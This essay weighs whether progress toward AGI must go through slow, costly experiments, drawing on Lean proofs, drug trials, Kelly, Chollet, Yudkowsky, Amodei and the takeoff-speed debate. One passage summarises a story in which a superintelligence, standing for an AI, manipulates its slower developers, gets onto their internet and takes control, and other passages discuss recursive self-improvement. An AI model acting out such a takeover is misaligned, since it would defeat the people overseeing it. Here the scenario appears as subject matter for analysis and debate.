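# Must AI progress go through slow experiment? The case for a gradual, science-driven path to AGI and the case against it

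## What the claim says and what would count against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Researchers disagree about how such systems will come about and how quickly they will change the world. Some expect a gradual path of ordinary scientific work, in which people or machines propose an idea, test it, measure the result and correct the idea, in one field after another. Others expect that enough intelligence, or one good idea, could produce large jumps with little of that work. Much of the disagreement depends on how much time and money a test takes, which varies enormously between fields.

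On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for a person to read, but it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another in just under 28 minutes, both on large computers. Lean's own checker takes much longer. Still, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof one day after its release, in their statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

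Rentosertib is a proposed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. The company needed 18 months to reach a drug candidate, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, and 30 months from the start of the search to the end of the first small tests in people. A trial in 71 patients followed, with 12 weeks of treatment. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a larger trial, which should give about 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. A better-designed molecule would not shorten that treatment period.

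In both cases somebody had an idea and needed feedback, meaning information from a test, measurement or use that shows whether an idea works. The cost of feedback is the money, time and equipment that one informative test takes. A domain is a field of work, such as mathematics or drug development, with its own problems and way of testing answers. A verifier is a procedure, usually a program, that checks answers automatically. Lean is a very good verifier for mathematics, but medicine has nothing comparable for checking whether a drug helps patients.

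A verifier such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's mathematics library.

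### Two claims, each in three strengths

People who say that AI progress must go through slow experiment often treat two claims as one. The first, about building AI, is that developers can only make more capable systems by running many experiments. The second, about using AI, is that even a very capable system must run costly tests in each domain to make progress there.

Either could be true without the other. AI research happens on computers, so systems might improve very fast and then spend years waiting for cell cultures and clinical trials. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI might soon improve at a radically faster rate, but concede that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Alternatively, AGI might take many decades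 of research and then find cures in data that biologists already have. Slow drug trials are therefore poor evidence that AGI is far off, and rapid progress in chatbots is poor evidence that someone will soon cure Alzheimer's.

Each claim also has three versions. The weakest is that progress requires experiments. A stronger version is that progress moves only as fast as the experiments, however good the thinking gets. The strongest is that progress will take decades.

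Progress can depend on experiment without taking decades. Suppose a result takes *n* rounds of experiment, one after another, and each round takes a time *d* for thinking and design and a time *t* for the test itself. The total is *n* × (*d* + *t*). Ten rounds, each with a year of design and a year of testing, would take twenty years. An AI that did the design instantly would cut the total to ten years, all of it testing. If it also picked more informative tests, it might need fewer rounds. Three rounds would take three years, with each test still taking a full year.

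Someone who says "decades" therefore has to show not only that experiments are necessary but also that *n* × *t* will stay large. This means showing that even an excellent scientist would need many rounds in sequence, and that nobody will find a much quicker test.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes roughly this middle position on biology in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit how much even smarter systems can add. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* found even this too cautious, and doubted anyone could be confident that most of those factors can't be sped up or worked around.

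### What makes feedback costly

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much quicker to check than to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that this gap matters for AI because the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei thinks the best tasks for training have an objectively right answer that can be checked in seconds. It also helps if many answers can be checked at once, if the results contain little noise, and if the score shows how good an answer is as well as whether it passes.

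Experiments are less convenient in most of science. Some are expensive, and particle physicists cannot test some of their ideas without a collider that costs billions. Delay can be a worse problem than price, because money often cannot shorten it. For example, it takes months to tell whether a lung disease has slowed. AI developers also have to wait, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs for current models can take three months or more.

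Experimental results are also noisy. In the 71-patient trial of rentosertib, the amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 taking 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. That is encouraging, but patients vary, and groups this small can differ by luck. A clearer answer requires recruiting more people and treating them for longer.

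A quick test can also measure the wrong thing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized. The mistake came to light only when hospitals used the tool and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

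Danger also limits testing. A chess program can lose a million games while it learns, but nobody will let a self-driving car crash a million times. Tests also differ in how many can run at once. A hundred computers can check a hundred proofs at the same time, and a hundred laboratories can test a hundred molecules, but if the design of each molecule depends on the result for the one before, only one laboratory can work at a time.

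People can sometimes make results faster to check. For *2-Coloring Cycles in One Round* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, language models did most of the work of finding the proofs. Such proofs are hard and slow for experts to verify, so the researchers had the models write them in Lean too, which lets a program check them. The Lean version has more than 17,000 lines and takes tens of minutes to compile from scratch. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can do something similar for the human lung, say with a simulation good enough to replace part of a trial.

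### How developers train current models

How slow or expensive feedback is also affects how good a model becomes. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely. Developers then train the model on examples of good work by people. But Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

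Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. A verifier is very useful here because training requires scoring a very large number of attempts, and a program can repeatedly run code against tests or compare arithmetic answers with the right ones. The OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were previously very good at tasks that are easy to verify. Hsu said the tasks people want help with are messier, and an answer may be mostly correct with a few errors.

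So when feedback is hard to get, a domain advances more slowly, because it takes longer both to test new ideas and to train a model that might have them. Transfer, meaning improvement in one domain that comes from training or progress in another, would be a way around this. If practice on mathematics and code also makes a model better at planning biology experiments, developers can train it where feedback is easy to get and still make progress in biology. Without transfer, someone has to gather the feedback separately in each domain.

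### Who holds which view

On the gradual side, Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *Thinkism* that thinking cannot replace experiments, which take calendar time however smart the experimenter is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, partly because each sector will need its own rounds of trial and correction. They expect this even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so their claim is mainly about the use of AI.

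Some writers argue that AI could advance in large jumps. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn far more from each observation than human scientists do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, could reach superintelligence with little further research.

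Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an explosion in which AI systems would run a great many experiments on computers and learn from them quickly, so they don't fit neatly into either group.

### What each view predicts

The gradual view can be tested only if "experiment" is defined narrowly. All learning involves trying things, so if every attempt that a program makes and scores inside a computer qualified as an experiment, no evidence could count against the view. The claim worth arguing about is that AI progress must go through experiments that are slow, expensive or scarce.

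Even then, "experiment cannot be skipped" is hard to disprove in a field like medicine. If an AI designed a perfect drug at the first attempt, doctors would still need a trial to find out that it was perfect. The stronger versions of the claim are easier to test. A large speed-up in a domain whose testing capacity had stayed the same would count against the view that experiment sets the pace. The "decades" version would be false if a costly domain made as much progress in a few years as it would have made in several decades at its earlier rate, even if every step involved an experiment.

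If experiment sets the pace, AI should advance fastest where tests are quick and inexpensive, and other domains should lag until somebody finds an easier test. The AI results in mathematics in 2026 fit that pattern, but they do little to show which side is right, because anyone who knows how reinforcement learning works would expect mathematics to be among the first domains to advance. Later progress in the other domains will be better evidence. If intelligence can produce large jumps, a capable enough system should make big advances there too, with few new tests, and the lag should shrink even though the tests are as slow as before.

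The two views also make different predictions about transfer. On the gradual view, skill from one domain carries over weakly, so developers have to gather feedback again in each new one, while on the opposing view it carries over strongly. The result would be harder to interpret if skills carried over but facts did not. A model that has practised on code might plan excellent drug trials and still not know whether a particular molecule harms the liver. In that case, the measure to use is how many experiments the model needs per discovery, compared with good human scientists.

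AI research itself could, in principle, provide a cleaner test. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as current systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers on the computers it has today. Such companies now employ thousands of people. Suppose one of them added all that labour while its experiment compute, the computing power it uses to test research ideas, stayed fixed. If testing limits the speed of progress, most of the new researchers will be waiting to run experiments. If better thinking can substitute for testing, progress should speed up a great deal, because the same machines will be running much better experiments.

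Chan and colleagues observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That seems right, but it is only limited evidence about what adding researchers would do. A restaurant with one oven suffers badly if it loses nine cooks out of ten, but gains very little from hiring a thousand more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether computing power would limit AI research in the same way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, in which case the tests will get more expensive as the models grow. On the other hand, they can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much bigger ones, and might get better at it with more research.

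## The argument that thinking cannot replace experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without the slow work of experiment. In his 2008 essay on the idea for The Technium, Kelly imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on February 12, 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

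Kelly was attacking a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, learns to design proteins within hours, orders some by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. The argument against it has four premises:

1. People do not yet have the data to solve some important problems, such as aging.
2. Only experiments in the world can supply the missing data.
3. Many of these experiments take a fixed amount of time, however clever the experimenter is.
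4. Solving the problem takes many such experiments, one after another.

If all four are true, even a superintelligence would need a long time. Kelly's main examples are the cell, whose metabolism nobody can speed up, and particle physics, where physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new without a collider. In a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, Kelly argues that inventing new kinds of minds also takes data and trial and error, so an AI could not design a smarter successor by thinking alone.

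The first three premises show only that a superintelligence would have to wait for at least one experiment. The case for any longer delay depends on the fourth, which Kelly does little to defend beyond asserting that immortality would take many generations of experiments on living things. Kelly concedes that AI will speed up discovery significantly and will ask questions no human would ask. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a transformation in two days, but a much weaker reason to doubt one in ten years.

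Kelly argues that simulation doesn't get around the need for slow experiments, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody still has to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. Leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except how it moves. The need for checking is a more serious problem, because nobody yet knows what a model of the human liver can safely ignore, and finding out will take experiments on livers. After that, though, the model could replace many later experiments.

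### How much experience a mind needs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a related argument in the 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so improving only the brain would soon bring little further gain, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory. Chollet's main evidence was science. It constantly improves its own tools, but Chollet judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

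In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has not sped up, but blames human bureaucracies. He also accepts that any mind needs some experience to apply its general ability to a specific problem, but objects that it may not need much. He says nothing in Chollet's argument shows that learning takes three decades rather than three days.

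Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin except that it may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the learner can use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability, to estimate the chance of heads on the next flip as (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). Before any flips, the estimate is one half. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, a couple of hundred flips are enough to bring the estimate close to 73%, even though the learner started out ignorant. The same rule would have worked for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

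This is a good reply to Chollet, but it doesn't answer Kelly's argument. Two hundred flips take a few minutes. If every observation were a three-month study and each had to wait for the last, two hundred observations would take fifty years.

Yudkowsky's best real example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on an AI discussion forum, objects that Go is a special case because self-play provides almost unlimited data. This seems right. The program had the complete rules of Go, so it could determine for certain who had won each game without outside information. AlphaGo Zero shows that people can be very far from the best possible performance even after centuries of practice, but it doesn't show that a program could surpass them the same way in biology, where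 nobody knows the complete rules.

The same essay gives readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many scientists would surely take the papers. But the papers would contain good ideas as well as measurements, so choosing them does not show that data matters more than intelligence.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, since the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. Even this guess, from someone who expects large jumps, assumes that waiting and limited computing power would cancel 95% of the extra speed, though the researchers would still fit fifty years of AI research into one.

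### Letting AI run the trials

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, agree with Kelly that AI cannot get far beyond human knowledge by studying what people have written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that one trained 300 years ago would have reasoned as Newton did. People got past each stage by forming and testing hypotheses, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

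Silver and Sutton expect AI systems, not people, to run the tests. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a verifier. Silver and Sutton expect later systems to operate telescopes and laboratory robots in a similar way and to learn from the measured results. They think this matters because experts who rate an AI's proposals in advance will tend to reject ideas they don't appreciate, whereas a measurement can show that such an idea works. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around one billion dollars in its first funding round.

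The proposal removes the human experimenter but still requires experiments, and how much time this saves depends on the domain. An agent can get feedback from a proof checker a hundred million times. Silver and Sutton also describe an agent that learns to reduce global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels, which would wait far longer to find out whether any single action had helped. They acknowledge that drug trials cannot finish overnight and that this may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

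### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Laboratory robots would do little to supply the kinds of knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Much of what people in a company or hospital know about their work is tacit. Nobody has written it down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI developers will have to learn from how AI is used in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules may stop developers from pooling what they learn.

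Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits where AI would have to experiment on people, as in drug testing or economic policy. They doubt that societies will allow such experiments to expand rapidly, and think societies shouldn't.

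Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners got large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They had to find out what worked by trying it across many industries.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they say so little about self-improving AI. Many of the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

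This is a stronger argument than Kelly's about how AI will be used, because it gives reasons why learning must happen in many places and in small steps. But it relies on a history in which each factory had to train its own managers. If one self-driving car learns to handle an unusual junction, the company can send the improvement to every other car in the fleet. An AI that worked inside thousands of firms could also learn things nobody ever wrote down by watching how people do their jobs. How quickly it learned would depend partly on how much those firms let it see and share.

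### Fewer, smaller and better tests

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but disputes how many a superintelligence would need and how long they would have to take.

Some of the post's examples suggest that people often have enough data and fail to use it. The ancient Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flights came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but people took more than two thousand years to make microscopes from them. A cleverer civilisation might have built both much sooner, though the Romans would still have had to build a balloon and see whether it flew.

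Another example is less convincing. *Think Twice* cites a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven, and takes this as evidence that a suitable mind can draw correct conclusions from very little information. But the participants had presumably seen Napoleon's portrait before, so the picture only had to remind them of a face they knew. They would have learned nothing about a stranger's face from a picture that small.

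The post then gives four ways to speed up experiments: run them faster, make them smaller, run many at once, and choose more useful ones. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time and uses only 23 nanolitres of each. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

These points weaken Kelly's fourth premise the most. If experiments can run side by side, and if a better scientist needs fewer of them, then a problem that takes many slow rounds of experiment today might not always do so. The points do little to weaken the premise that some experiments take a fixed time. *Think Twice* proposes building chemical networks that imitate a cell and run faster, but somebody would have to check them against real cells. The post also suggests that a superintelligence might work on a timescale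 of microseconds, which is true of its thinking, but the mice in its experiments would still age at the normal rate.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), approaches the question as an economist might. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes it gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence became plentiful, and suggests five limits:

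- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vast increase in computing power would let people predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many quick methods.
- Physical laws limit such things as the speed of signals and the density of computer chips.

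Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Drugs that work very well would also need smaller trials than today's marginally effective drugs.

Amodei still estimates that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and the same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for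 general gene editing.

This is reasonable evidence that more talent would help, but it doesn't establish a figure of ten. Successful scientists also attract money, equipment and good students, so skill is not the only reason they make repeated discoveries. And in hindsight, the right idea for CRISPR seems more obvious than it was when biologists had many other ideas to pursue.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both are speed-ups of at least a hundred times, but the longer period gives scientists time to repeat slow experiments, and many projects can run at once. If every cure needed four successive year-long rounds of experiments, nobody could produce a cure in a year, but a hundred teams could produce a hundred cures in four years.

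### The smallest number of tests

How many rounds a very good experimenter would need is partly a mathematical question. Suppose that exactly one of *N* hypotheses is true, that all are equally likely at the start, and that each test has *k* possible outcomes and never gives a wrong result. After *m* tests, there are at most *k*^*m* possible sequences of results. To be certain of finding the true hypothesis, the experimenter needs a different sequence for each one, so *k*^*m* must be at least *N*. This means that

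*m* ≥ log *N* / log *k*.

No amount of intelligence can beat this bound, because it comes from counting the possible results and holds however the tests are chosen. If the tests are noisy, the experimenter will need more of them. But the bound rises slowly with the number of hypotheses. With yes/no tests, a thousand hypotheses require ten tests and a million require only twenty.

Suppose that one of 1,024 compounds cures a disease in mice, and that each test takes three months and gives a yes or no answer. The time needed to find the cure depends greatly on how the experimenter arranges the tests.

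| Method | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try one compound at a time | about 512 on average | about 128 years |
| Test half of the remaining compounds together each time | 10 | two and a half years |
| Test ten overlapping groups at once | 10 | three months |
| Test every compound separately at once | 1,024 | three months |

Halving takes ten tests because each result rules out half of the compounds that are left, and 1,024 halved ten times is 1. To run all ten tests together, the experimenter numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which gives each one a ten-digit label of 0s and 1s. One group contains every compound with a 1 in the first place, another contains every compound with a 1 in the second place, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the label of the compound that works. The experimenter can choose all the groups in advance because none of them depends on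 the result of another test.

Testing every compound separately is just as fast and requires no cleverness, but it takes about a hundred times as many tests. When tests are small and inexpensive, as with the machine that handles 1,536 compounds at once, extra spending can substitute for intelligence.

The grouped tests are impractical because nobody can give a mouse 512 drugs at once and learn anything useful. If each test can cover only one compound, a "no" rules out just one of the 1,024 possibilities. The bound of ten tests is still correct, but no experimenter can reliably get near it. If the tests also have to run one after another, the experimenter can improve only their order.

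A better scientist might still save a lot of time by guessing well. Suppose an AI uses the existing literature to narrow the field to 16 equally likely compounds. If the right one is always among them, the search takes eight or nine tests on average, or about two years. If the shortlist is wrong one time in ten, and the AI then has to work through the other 1,008, the average rises to about 60 tests, or 15 years. That is far less than 128 years, but about seven times as long as the search would take if the shortlist were always right.

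Good guesses also depend on existing data. If earlier experiments contain clues about which compounds are likely to work, a more intelligent reader may find clues that people have missed. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about how far this might go. But no reader can rank the 1,024 compounds better than chance if the existing data fit all of them equally well.

The calculation also assumes that the true answer is on the list. In science, often nobody has thought of it yet, and a good idea can save decades of testing the wrong things. An AI could speed up research a lot by thinking of such ideas, without violating the bound, although somebody would still have to test them against the alternatives.

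A more intelligent researcher can therefore design experiments faster, avoid uninformative tests and find ways to run the rest in parallel. But that researcher cannot use existing data to tell apart explanations that fit them equally well, or get the result of a three-month test in a week without finding a quicker test that is just as informative. Kelly's fourth premise holds where scientists must try candidates one at a time, with little evidence about which to try first. If they can group the candidates, rank them or test them all at once, the same problem might take months.

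## The argument that large jumps need few experiments

People who expect AI to advance in large jumps give four main reasons, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest. An AI might redesign itself. It might learn far more than people do from data they already have. In human evolution, a modest change to the ape brain seems to have produced a large gain in ability, so a modest change to an AI might do so too. And researchers might discover a learning method that is simpler and much more powerful than today's.

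### An AI that designs its successor

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He did expect that people would need research to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design it.

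This shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares this process to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

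Self-improvement would also slow to almost nothing if each equal gain took exponentially more work. Suppose *w* units of work produce log *w* units of improvement, which the AI adds to its next round of work. A first round of a million units yields about 13.8 units of improvement, and adding them raises the next round's yield by only about 0.00001. Yudkowsky thinks the real returns are much better, mainly because of what evolution achieved with human brains.

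The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

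Experiments could slow self-improvement in the same way. Suppose each version of an AI can design one that is 10% more capable. If each new version takes a day and the gains continue, the AI will be more than a quadrillion times as capable after a year. If each version needs a three-month training run, it will be 46% more capable.

Yudkowsky recognises this problem, but expects an AI to choose improvements that produce results quickly. It could rewrite its own code or rent existing computers instead of waiting for a new chip factory. A gain of 0.1% every hour is much better than a hundredfold gain every year, because the hourly gains compound to more than six thousandfold in a year. But this would work only if the AI kept finding such gains, and if an hour was long enough to tell whether a change had helped.

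He also argues that thinking, not equipment, limits most research today. His evidence is that most laboratories close overnight so that people can sleep, whereas physicists schedule every minute on a particle accelerator. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a closed laboratory may still be waiting for a result while, for example, its cell cultures grow.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI learns to predict the structures of proteins, orders some proteins from an online laboratory and soon builds molecular machines with them. The AI system AlphaFold 2 has since predicted structures well enough to replace some laboratory measurements, but no such machines have followed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky says that AlphaFold 2 had not yet had much real-world effect, and blames bureaucracy. Predicting structures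 was evidently not the only hard step, but AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program, so this tells us little about what a superintelligence could do with the same predictions.

### Evidence that nobody has used

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a clever enough reader could learn from a little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that carries information. They stop after a month and a half, having sent about four million bits, which form a picture. Scientists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives, and they narrow the explanations to two leading theories. The second picture rules one out. By the fifth, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

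The people in the story turn out to live in a simulation run by beings who are less intelligent and think far more slowly than they do. In what the beings experience as three days, the people work out the beings' psychology, talk their way onto the beings' internet and take control. The people represent a superintelligent AI, and the beings represent its human developers.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in the evidence he had. Mathematicians had already invented the geometry that Einstein needed for general relativity, his theory of gravity. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from data, since each extra bit rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities.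 But he thinks human scientists come nowhere near this limit.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, objects that the frames would fit far too many theories. The apple might fall because it and the Earth attract each other. But the ground might also exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. Watching two apples would not help, because their pull on each other is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish could measure such a force only by building a special balance with balls of about 160 kilograms and shielding it from the air. To check Einstein's theory against Newton's, astronomers had to photograph starlight during an eclipse and look for a bend of about a two-thousandth of a degree.

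Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why more intelligence would not solve this problem. For two theories *A* and *B* and some data *D*,

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)].

The left side gives the odds between the theories after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right gives the odds beforehand, and the second compares how well the theories predicted the data. If they predicted it equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A million more frames of the same kind would leave that ratio at 1. A more intelligent reader might think of more theories, start with more sensible odds and work out each theory's predictions more accurately, but would still need different data to choose between *A* and *B*.

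titotal illustrates the point with a trick. The post shows a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, invites readers to work out how anyone could deduce general relativity from them, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that produced them contained no theory of gravity at all.

Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, which is easier to defend than the claim that it would deduce the theory. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration, and titotal's spaceship is an example of the same ambiguity. But general relativity would be one of a great many hypotheses, and of little use until further evidence distinguished it from the others.

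A real AI would have the whole scientific literature to work with, as well as the apple. Whether that is enough depends on the domain. A better reader of the literature might have seen the use of CRISPR sooner. For a new molecule that nobody has swallowed, the existing data may be consistent with it being either safe or toxic. Even the geniuses in *That Alien Message* have to revise their theory when the third picture arrives, and they later learn from the beings' physics experiments and send orders to the beings' laboratories.

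### From apes to people

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the difference evolved in only a few million years. Yet humans can do algebra and fly to the Moon, and chimpanzees can do neither. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can greatly increase its ability. Natural selection produced this change without foresight, so he expects researchers, or an AI that can study its own design, to do better.

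Yudkowsky also argues that the gains did not shrink as brains improved. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less, and extra thinking were of little use, evolution should have shrunk the brain and used the energy elsewhere. But the brains of human ancestors grew, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. He admits this is weak evidence about the size of the gains. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests the pressure for bigger brains had faded by then.

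However, evolution is a poor example of progress with little experiment. Every animal that lived and died was in effect a test of its genes, and these tests went on for millions of years. The ape example may show that a small change can have large effects, but it doesn't show that anyone could find that change without many trials.

The brain's share of the gain is also disputed. A person who grew up alone could not build a rocket either. People have language and writing, so each generation can add to what earlier ones learned. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search that runs across many brains at once and continues when any of them dies. If culture produced most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, a better brain might add much less than the gap suggests. AI already has much of the benefit of culture, because developers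 train it on what people have written. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* likewise rejects human evolution as a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI.

Yudkowsky replies that people may have gained only a small part of the benefits of sharing knowledge. They have to explain everything in words and spend years teaching each newcomer, whereas AIs could copy a skill exactly or run thousands of Einsteins at once. This is a good reply, and such copying would make a large population of AIs far more effective than the same number of people. But copying only spreads what somebody has already learned. If one AI needs a three-month experiment to find something out, its copies also have to wait three months for the result.

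In the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano objects that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that the ability to do science was a side effect. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can jump suddenly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to build a somewhat worse AGI first, with almost as large an effect. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

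Doubling in four years would still mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's argument, notes that even his gradual path is much faster than any mainstream view.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can have most of a technology's parts but very little of its effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. He says Christiano has shown that AI might follow a smoother path than evolution did, but not that it will. He grants that current training methods, which pick up many shallow patterns from enormous datasets, lead to a somewhat smoother path.

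Christiano gives a good reason not to treat the chimpanzee as a failed attempt at an engineer. But evolution did happen to produce a change that helped in many domains at once, which is some evidence that AI developers could find one too. Christiano seems to agree that the question is open, since *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

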